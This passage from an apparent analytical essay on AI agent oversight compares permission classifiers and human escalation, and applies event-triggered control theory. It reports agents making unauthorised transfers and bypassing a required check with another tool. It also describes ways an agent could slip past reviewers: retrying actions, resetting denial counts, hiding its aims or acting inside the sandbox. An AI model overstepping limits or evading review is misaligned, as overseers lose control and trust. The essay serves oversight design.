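| | False alarms per day | Misses per day | Consultations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 85 | 0.13 | 87 |
| Both stages | 4 | 0.34 | 6 |

The second stage prevents about 81 false alarms a day and adds about 0.2 misses. If reviewers are perfect, it is worth keeping unless a miss costs more than roughly 390 reviews, or about $780 at $2 each. With the $10,000 loss used earlier, the second stage would save $162 a day in reviews but add about $2,080 a day in expected losses, so the company should drop it and have a person review everything the first stage flags.

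However, a reviewer who gets 87 requests a day will probably read them less carefully than one who gets 6. The first stage alone would send the reviewer 1.87 dangerous actions a day, and both stages together would send 1.66. If the reviewer caught 80% of the dangerous actions among 87 requests and 90% among 6, both arrangements would stop about 1.5 a day. Adding the second stage would then give the reviewer 81 fewer requests a day while stopping about as many dangerous actions. If the heavier load reduced the reviewer's catch rate by more than that, adding the second stage would stop more dangerous actions, even though fewer would reach the reviewer.

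These results depend heavily on which actions the classifier judges. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk wasn't. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The tasks concentrated on ambiguous permission, where Anthropic also found most of its misses, so these error rates reflect hard cases rather than ordinary use. Both sets of figures also predate the current default classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5. The March version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

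### Auto-review for Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It keeps the sandbox boundary as the trigger but sends requests to cross it to a separate agent instead of the user. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user had 3 requests to answer instead of 720.

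The agent in the running example takes 10,000 actions in ten days, and at the invented base rate of 0.2%, 20 of them would be dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review denied only 7. OpenAI's real base rate may be far lower than 0.2%, or Auto-review may have missed many dangerous actions. We can't tell which from the snapshot, because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions, or of the 9,280 inside the sandbox, were dangerous.

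Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, because ordinary traffic at OpenAI contains too few of them. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted, and 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when other attacks were included, such as deleting or tampering with data. This was mainly because Auto-review allowed actions it rated as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed with those ratings.

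Synthetic tests can be misleading, though. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers generated the attacks.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned another test of Auto-review from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Auto-review, 5.83% did. The protection therefore reduced successful attacks by about 69%, which is useful but well below 99.3%. The two figures measure different things, since an attack that never leads to a boundary request never reaches the reviewer, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude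 models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This access lets it confirm, for example, that the file the agent wants to delete is the one the user named, but also exposes it to persuasion and planted instructions. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. In Anthropic's comparison, hiding this material worked better, but the comparison covered only Anthropic's own classifier, and the result might not hold for a reviewer that can check what it reads.

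Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

### Cursor's version

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made its Auto-review mode the recommended default in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a call on the user's list of safe actions runs immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier. The classifier is a small, fast model that can open files, so it can read `script.py` before deciding whether the agent may run it.

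Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with 1% in the Codex snapshot, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about twelve hours of work inside the company and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate. The higher block rate could therefore mean that Cursor's classifier is stricter, makes more mistakes, or reviews riskier actions.

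They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the instructions were too vague and tightened them. An agent could easily get around a block from such an inconsistent classifier by proposing the action again.

Cursor's users can write "always ask" rules in plain English, such as one requiring approval for every command to Amazon's cloud service. These rules only steer Cursor's classifier towards blocking an action, so they are weaker than Claude Code's explicit rules, which apply before its classifier runs. Cursor's launch announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

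### A person only after repeated denials

All three systems consult a model first and a person later, if at all. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* describes a similar design for another coding agent.

| System | What the reviewing model receives | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | The user's messages, the agent's commands and some facts about the repository | After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, or earlier if the agent asks |
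| Codex Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its commands and their results | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, or earlier if the agent asks |
| Cursor Auto-review | The proposed action, the user's current request, custom instructions and any files it opens | When the agent still wants to go ahead after a block |

Claude Code and Codex therefore guarantee a person's involvement based on the number of denials, rather than on a property of the action. This makes a wrong block much less disruptive, because the agent usually tries another route without interrupting anyone. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, an agent would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 denials after about 5,000 harmless actions. With the first stage alone, it would reach the limit after about 235, which takes less than two hours in the running example.

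The value-of-information rule supports this treatment of blocked actions. With both stages and the invented base rate, about 29% of blocked actions would be dangerous. The block has already stopped those, so asking a person can only recover the benefit of the other 71%. If a harmless action would bring $100, asking is worth about $71 on average, far more than the $2 it costs. If the agent can get the same result in a safer way, asking would recover almost nothing, so the agent should carry on without asking.

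No person sees the actions that the model approves, which is the weakness of the arrangement. The counting rule also gives an agent several tries. Suppose an agent proposes three versions of a dangerous action and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one version gets through before a third denial brings in a person. The real chance may be lower, because a classifier that blocks one version will often block the next for the same reason. It could also be higher, because each denial comes with an explanation that might help the agent find a version that passes.

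Both companies tell their agents not to work around a denial, but these are only instructions, like Lemkin's freeze. In Codex, one approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with dangerous ones could avoid that limit. This is presumably why both systems also limit total denials, but an agent could make nine denied requests in fifty without reaching Codex's limit. Calling a person after the first denial would be safer for an action that could destroy a company's data.

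When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it has no person to consult, so it ends the process if it reaches the limit. It also denies an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict, so a technical failure doesn't count as consent.

### What single actions don't show

Suppose a company has three copies of a backup and an agent deletes them one at a time to save space. The first two deletions do no harm, since a copy remains, but the third destroys the backup because the other copies are already gone. A trigger that checks only the command can't distinguish the third deletion from the first two, since each removes a single file of about the same size and age.

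A classifier that receives the earlier commands can catch some combinations. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier is supposed to evaluate what the script does. It could also detect the two earlier deletions, but its input wouldn't include the original number of backups unless the user had mentioned it or the commands revealed it. Harm that builds up over hundreds of ordinary actions is even harder to catch and calls for a trigger that monitors trends.

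Other dangerous actions never reach a classifier. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When these edits are included, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. It did worst on tasks to clean up old files and resources, where it missed 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agents edited the files that record the system's state, which had much the same effect as running the commands that the classifier would have checked.

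Anthropic skips these edits because developers can inspect them later through version control. A developer can find and fix a bug in a web page before release, but later inspection comes too late if another program acts on the file as soon as it changes, for example by shutting down every server that is no longer on a list. Restoring the list won't recover data that existed only on those servers. A company could reduce this risk by sending edits to such files for review, but it would first have to identify them.

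Even reviewing every action would be imperfect, because monitors that see only an agent's actions are becoming less reliable as models improve, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Some dangers also depend on how the agent arrived at an action. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The classifier receives the command containing the job's name, but not the search results, so it can't distinguish an exact match from a guess. The agent had the search results and could have asked the user which job to cancel.

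## When the agent itself decides to ask

An agent often has information that an outside check lacks, as in the "cancel my job" incident. It has read files that no outside check receives and tried approaches that failed, and it may have given two options nearly equal probabilities. Letting the agent start consultations itself puts this information to use, but only if the agent asks when it is uncertain and does so before the damage is done.

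### What an agent can be unsure about

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old customer records. The agent may not know what the user wants, since "old" could mean one year or five. It may not know a fact, such as whether last night's backup ran. Or it may not know whether it is authorised, because the finance team also uses the records and the user may not have the right to delete them.

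Each doubt calls for a different response. The agent can usually check the backup without asking anyone. Only the user knows what "old" means. The question about authority may have to go to someone in finance, because the user can't settle it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions. If a required detail is missing, its agent asks for it by name. If the agent can't confirm something it needs to know, it pauses. If the next step would create a binding commitment that nobody has explicitly approved, it states the consequences and requests approval.

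A single confidence score hides these differences. An agent can be 99% sure that a deletion will do exactly what the user asked and still lack permission, like the agent in Sato's chemotherapy example. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that separates two of these doubts. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, where 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The agent must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. It reports its confidence in the action separately, so it must still ask even when that confidence is high.

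### How eight models decided

To escalate well, an agent has to estimate its chance of being right and compare the estimate with a sensible threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested these two abilities separately. They gave records of real human decisions to eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

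In most runs the prompt included an accuracy signal, such as the statement that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied this figure to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
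| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

Every decision had two options, so guessing would be right half the time, and GPT-5-mini acted on odds only slightly better than that. A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

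These prompts didn't specify how bad a wrong action was compared with an escalation, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that only replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get far fewer consultations. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when its prediction is more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction that is 65% likely to be right, with an expected loss 1.4 times that of escalating. GPT-5-nano would usually escalate when its prediction is 85% likely to be right, even though the expected loss from acting would be only 0.6 times that of escalating.

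The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model now escalated 30% of the time, they took its self-estimate to be the stated accuracy at which it had escalated 30% of the time before. By this measure the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. Because the method is indirect, a model that escalates more when a topic seems sensitive would look underconfident, whatever its real estimate.

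DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the behaviour. They told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, let them reason more, or did both, and counted how often the models made the choice the 75% threshold requires.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
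| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often.

Fine-tuning did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the prompt left out the accuracy, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time overall, and between 48% and 68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it the cost rule but not how to estimate its own reliability, which a deployed agent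 has to do. A company with records of similar past decisions could supply the figure, or use a method such as conformal prediction to set the escalation threshold from those records.

### Stronger models on longer tasks

None of these eight models is still among the strongest, and a single prediction is much simpler than a task with dozens of steps. Newer tests cover stronger models that use tools, but these tests also predate the latest releases.

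*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other differs in one detail that should make it refuse or ask, such as a missing parameter or a file marked 2024 that the official registry lists as 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4% and GPT-5.5 at 52.5%. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop.

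The stakes made almost no difference. The models refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only called for a report, though under the cost rule they should be much more willing to ask when a mistake does lasting damage. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

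*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps created by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions aimed at a real gap. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39%. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%. The scoring is harsh, because an agent that finds three gaps out of four still fails, but the models also missed many gaps when each was counted separately. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. Slightly more than half of each model's questions were relevant, so GPT-5.3-Codex's main problem was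 rarely asking.

Both tests support the premise that an agent runs into uncertainties during its work that an outsider wouldn't. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when Trinh and colleagues gave it just the task description. But agents often go ahead even when they have evidence of a problem. In 74% of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded on problems that emerged partway through a task, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures in HiL-Bench, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

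### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers everyday use of Claude Code, including 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

When Claude Code chose to stop, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and clarified a vague request 13% of the time, so about half of its stops concerned what the user wanted. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results. Requests for credentials or access made up 12%, and requests for approval before an action only 11%, so an agent that asks many questions may ask few about danger. The 11% figure may be low because Claude Code's default settings at the time already made users approve each action, so the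 agent had less reason to ask.

Users interrupted the agent for different reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent might have learned some of the missing context earlier by asking, but it may have had no sign that anything was missing. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but they also let the agent run without approval more often.

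Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers. Claude also sorted the stops by reason, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

### When a question comes too late

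Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it back at a fixed point in the run. On a set of short tool-using tasks where the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never got the answer (counting a success in any of three attempts), 78% if it came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. An answer about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway, but agents who got it at nine tenths succeeded less often than those who never got it (25% compared with 33%). Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

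An agent that builds a report for calendar quarters and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters has to redo its work. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask whenever they liked, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None typically asked early enough to fix an unclear goal. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found that models with similar final accuracy can differ a lot in how efficiently they ask and when they stop asking.

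This seems to conflict with the HiL-Bench result, where the agent could find few gaps before it started. The agent can avoid the conflict by starting with steps that don't commit it to an approach, such as reading the files and the database layout, and then asking its questions before it builds anything.

### Asking as a stopping problem

Shaikh works out mathematically when an agent should stop and hand over to a human. The agent keeps a running estimate of the chance that its final answer will be right. After each word or reasoning step, it measures its uncertainty, for example by how evenly its probabilities are spread over the possible next words. It then multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio, the frequency of that measurement in successful runs divided by its frequency in failed runs.

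Suppose 60% of runs succeed, so the odds of success start at 1.5. In Shaikh's simulation, uncertainty ranges from 0 to 1, and a reading of 0.6 is 0.44 times as common in successful runs as in failed ones. One such reading lowers the odds to 0.67, a 40% chance of success. A second lowers the chance to 23%.

At each step the agent compares handing over now with taking one more step and then deciding again. Let $b$ be its current estimate and $\kappa$ the cost of a step. As before, $c$ is the cost of handing over, $q$ the chance that the helper is right, and $L$ the loss from a mistake. The lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards is

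$$V_t(b) = \min\big\{\,c + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid B_t = b]\,\big\}$$

where $B_{t+1}$ is the estimate after the next reading. This is an *optimal stopping* problem, and a computer can solve it by starting at the last step and working backwards. Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at each step and hands over when the estimate is below it. The proof assumes that, given whether the run will succeed, each reading is independent of the others. Real readings aren't.

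In the simulation, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for handing over, and 0.002 for each of 40 steps, and the helper is right 90% of the time. The confidence threshold below which the agent should hand over stays between 2% and 8% for almost the whole run, then jumps to 75% at the last step. Because the penalty for each step is so small, the agent should nearly always gather more evidence first. Under a simpler rule that only compares handing over with finishing alone, the agent hands over 62% of the tasks after one word.

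An agent that acts on the world can't copy that schedule, because its next step might be the deletion. The low thresholds suit thinking and reading. Just before an action it can't undo, the agent should use the much higher threshold, because later evidence won't help, just as it wouldn't at Shaikh's last step. The agents that cancelled the flight before reading the rebooking instructions went wrong at this point.

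Shaikh's agent also hands over to a stronger model rather than a person. The stronger model finishes the task, whereas a human reviewer usually answers and hands the work back. The model is also always available and equally reliable every time. The mathematics would apply to a human reviewer with similar properties, but it is only an analogy for real reviewers. The only test on real models so far used a small coding model that deferred to a larger one. It confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions, using a single fixed threshold instead of the full schedule.

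The simulation also shows how self-escalation can fail. When Shaikh altered 30% of the failing runs so that their readings looked like those of successful runs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the agent handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%. A company that tracked only how often the agent asked for help could easily mistake this for progress.

### Training that rewards finishing

When an agent decides for itself whether to ask a human, its training may push it towards not asking. Suppose training gives an agent one point for each finished task and nothing for a task that a reviewer stops, and the reviewer would refuse one proposal in five. An agent that goes ahead without asking earns 1 point per task, while an agent that asks averages 0.8. Training would then favour agents that skip the question, or that word it so that the reviewer says yes, even if they have no hostile aim.

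Trinh and colleagues point out that standard tests of coding agents have a similar flaw, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asks. Some behaviour in AgentAbstain also fits the objection. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing, and Claude Opus 4.7 got round a required check by using a different tool. In most models, success on the "act" half of a pair was associated with slightly less success on the "stop" half. These findings suggest that better task-solving won't fix the problem by itself, though they don't prove that training for completion caused it.

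Training can also make models better at stopping to ask. Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that did better at stopping than at acting, and newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks.

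That reward sets an implicit threshold for asking. Counting only the per-question amounts, asking raises the expected reward only if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The final reward lowers this threshold to about 15% in a task with four gaps. This is reasonable for missing requirements but far too high for dangerous actions, where the agent in the earlier example should ask even at a 1 in 4,500 chance. A company that wants its agent to ask before dangerous actions would have to train it with penalties that match the harm those actions could cause.

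### What developers tell their models

Developers also write instructions about asking. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

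OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, puts more weight on the model's judgment in situations its instructions don't cover, while keeping the model faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new one, a model should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it must not delegate work to get around a restriction. Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

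Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, relies comparatively less on rules of action and more on character and virtue. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

Wording such as "as appropriate" leaves the threshold to the model. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested would have used thresholds ranging from 53% to over 100%. A company that needs a particular threshold therefore has to state the costs and then measure what its agent does.

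### Adding questions without cancelling any

Neither training nor written instructions can make the agent's own judgment a sufficient safeguard. For example, planted text that misleads an agent about its task can also mislead it about whether to ask. The agent's questions are therefore usually recommended as a supplement to an outside trigger. Anthropic describes self-initiated stops as a complement to permission systems and human oversight.

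For this to work, the agent must be able to add consultations but never cancel the ones that the outside trigger requires. In the running example, the outside trigger misses 0.2 dangerous actions a day. Suppose the agent asks about only one in ten of those. If the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions they review, and each one that goes ahead costs $10,000, the agent's questions still prevent an average loss of $180 a day. That would pay for 90 questions at $2 each, although the reviewer would tire well before answering that many. Now suppose instead that the agent may waive a consultation when it judges an action safe, and that it is wrong about one in ten of the 1.8 dangerous actions that the trigger catches each day. The company would save at most $24 a day in reviews and lose an average of $1,620 a day.

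## Consulting when drift passes a bound: event-triggered control

A trigger has to monitor how far the work has moved since a person last looked. Otherwise it won't catch an agent that deletes three backup copies one at a time, or one that starts with a sign-up form and ends up reorganising the user table. For decades, control engineers have studied the similar problem of how far a machine may move before they measure it again.

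*Feedback control* means measuring a system, comparing the measurement with a target and correcting the difference. A thermostat does this for room temperature. In a digital system, a sensor usually sends measurements to a controller at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. In *event-triggered control*, the sensor sends a measurement only when the system's state meets some condition, which saves battery power and bandwidth on a shared network. Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe this as replacing the question of how fast a control system should respond with "exactly when should a control system respond?" Engineers tried versions of the idea in the 1960s, but most of the theory is much more recent.

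### Tabuada's rule

In 2007 the control theorist Paulo Tabuada proposed a general way to choose the condition. The controller keeps using the last measurement until the sensor sends a new one. Let $x$ be the system's present distance from its target, and let $e$ be the gap between the last measurement and $x$. In the simplest version of the rule, the sensor sends a new measurement when the size of $e$ reaches a chosen fraction $\sigma$ of the size of $x$. A rough measurement is enough to push the system the right way when it is far from the target, but the same error could push it the wrong way when it is close, so the allowed error shrinks as the system approaches the target.

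Take a system with a single variable:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u$$

Here $u$ is the controller's correction. Without it, $x$ grows at a rate proportional to its size and doubles every 0.69 units of time, much as a broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. A controller that measured $x$ continuously could apply $u = -2x$, which would give $dx/dt = -x$ and shrink $x$ towards zero.

With only occasional measurements, the controller has to use the last one, which equals $x + e$. The correction is then $u = -2(x + e)$, and

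$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - 2e$$

The first term moves the system towards its target. The second comes from the outdated measurement and may oppose the first. If the trigger keeps $|e|$ no larger than $\sigma|x|$, the second term is at most $2\sigma|x|$ in size, which is smaller than the first whenever $\sigma$ is below 1/2. In that case $x$ moves towards zero, so the system is stable. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $|x|$ shrinks at least half as fast as it would under continuous measurement.

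To see how often the trigger fires, call the last measurement $x_0$. The correction stays at $-2x_0$ until the next measurement, so after a time $t$ the state is $x_0(2 - \exp t)$ and the gap is $x_0(\exp t - 1)$. Setting the gap equal to $\sigma x$ gives the inter-event time, which is the time between two firings:

$$t = \ln\frac{1 + 2\sigma}{1 + \sigma}$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$, this is $\ln 1.2$, or about 0.18. If $x$ starts at 1, it has fallen to 0.8 by then, and the gap of 0.2 is a quarter of 0.8. The sensor sends a new measurement, $x$ falls to 0.64 over the next 0.18 units of time, and so on.

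Stability with sparse communication means that $x$ still reaches its target even though the controller receives no information between messages. There must also be some minimum time between messages, since a trigger could otherwise fire infinitely often in a finite time (*Zeno behaviour*). Tabuada proved that his rule has such a minimum under fairly general conditions, and Chu, Huang and Sun (2020) restate this in *Event triggering control for dynamical systems with designable minimum inter-event time*.

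The rule keeps the system stable but can send more messages than stability requires. In the example, the trigger sends more than five times as many measurements as a schedule of one per unit of time, which would also bring $x$ to zero. The limit of 1/2 is cautious because it allows for errors in either direction, but in this example the old measurement always overstates $x$, which makes the correction stronger.

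### The authorisation gap

For an AI agent, $x$ is the state of the work and $e$, the *authorisation gap*, is how far that state has moved from what the human last authorised. The agent continues on its last authorisation, as the controller continues on its last measurement, until the gap reaches a bound. It then consults the human, who accepts or changes the current state of the work, and the gap returns to zero.

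Suppose a user has authorised changes to a sign-up form. With illustrative points, the trigger counts one for each file the agent edits outside the form's folder and ten for each database table it alters, and the bound is 20. The agent edits twelve other files, for 12 points, and then proposes to alter the user table. That would bring the total to 22, so the agent must ask first. A trigger that scored each action separately against the same bound would not have fired.

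In the backup example, if the user last approved the state of the disk when it held three copies, the gap is the number deleted since then. With a bound of two, the agent has to ask before the second deletion, while two copies still exist.

An agent proposes an action before carrying it out, so the trigger can calculate the gap that the action would create and fire before the agent crosses the bound. Physical systems lack this advantage, since a sensor detects a gust of wind only once the gust has moved the aircraft.

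Tabuada's fraction works badly for AI agents, though. In his rule, $x$ is the distance from a target, so the tolerance shrinks as the system gets closer. If $x$ were the size of a software project, $\sigma = 0.25$ would let the agent rewrite a quarter of it before asking, and the permitted change would grow with the project. A fixed bound is more sensible, because an unauthorised change to the user table doesn't become less harmful when the company adds more web pages.

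### Comparison with periodic checks

In the scalar example, the trigger fires every 0.18 units of time, so a timer set to 0.18 would do the same job. Rajan and Tallapragada (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Inter-Event Times in Planar Systems under Event-Triggered Control*, explain that under rules of this type, the time to the next firing doesn't depend on the size of the state. In a system with one variable and no disturbances, nothing else could change it. They add that too few studies have calculated how much event-triggered control saves compared with a timer.

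The saving arises because the variable moves unpredictably. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) studies a variable that drifts at random, with no tendency to go up or down. The controller resets the variable to zero whenever it gets a distance $d$ from zero. If the variance of the drift grows by 1 per hour, the average time between resets is $d^2$ hours and the average squared error is $d^2/6$. A timer that resets the variable every $h$ hours gives an average squared error of $h/2$, because the variance climbs steadily from 0 to $h$ between resets. If both methods reset equally often on average, $h = d^2$, so the trigger's average squared error is a third of the timer's.

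For example, a bound of 1 leads to one reset an hour on average. With an hourly timer, the error has a 32% chance of being above 1 by the end of the hour, while the trigger keeps it from ever exceeding 1. The timer also resets the variable in hours when it has barely moved. To match the trigger's accuracy, the timer would have to reset the variable every 20 minutes.

Åström and Bernhardsson also report a ratio of 4.7 against ordinary periodic control, which applies a steady correction between measurements instead of an instant reset. The factor of 3 is the fairer comparison because both methods use instant resets. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that, for a single randomly drifting variable, no other event-triggered scheme with the same average rate does better.

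These results assume that the trigger monitors the variable continuously. An agent's trigger would more naturally check the gap once per action. *Periodic Event-Triggered Control Based on State Feedback*, by Heemels, Donkers and Teel, analyses a similar scheme, in which the system tests the condition only at set times. Åström and Bernhardsson found that periodic testing loses very little if the tests are much more frequent than the resets. An agent that checks the gap at every action and consults someone every hundred actions easily meets this requirement.

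Work can drift in many directions at once. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) extends the comparison to $n$ randomly drifting variables. The timer's variance is between $1 + 2/n$ and 3 times that of the best trigger. The lower figure applies when all the variables contribute equally to the cost function, and the ratio approaches 3 when one of them dominates. With ten equal variables, the ratio is only 1.2, because some variables drift a lot in any given hour and others very little. The total drift is therefore much the same from hour to hour, so a timer can be set to match it.

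If an agent's departures were spread evenly over code, data, spending, permissions and a dozen other things, a drift trigger might therefore do little better than an hourly check. It would do much better if most of the harm came from one of them, such as changes to customer data. The best trigger that Thelander Andrén and colleagues derive has a different bound in each direction, typically tighter where errors do more harm and looser where the noise is greater. In the sign-up example, this is a reason to count ten points for a table and one for a file.

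### Scheduling the next check in advance

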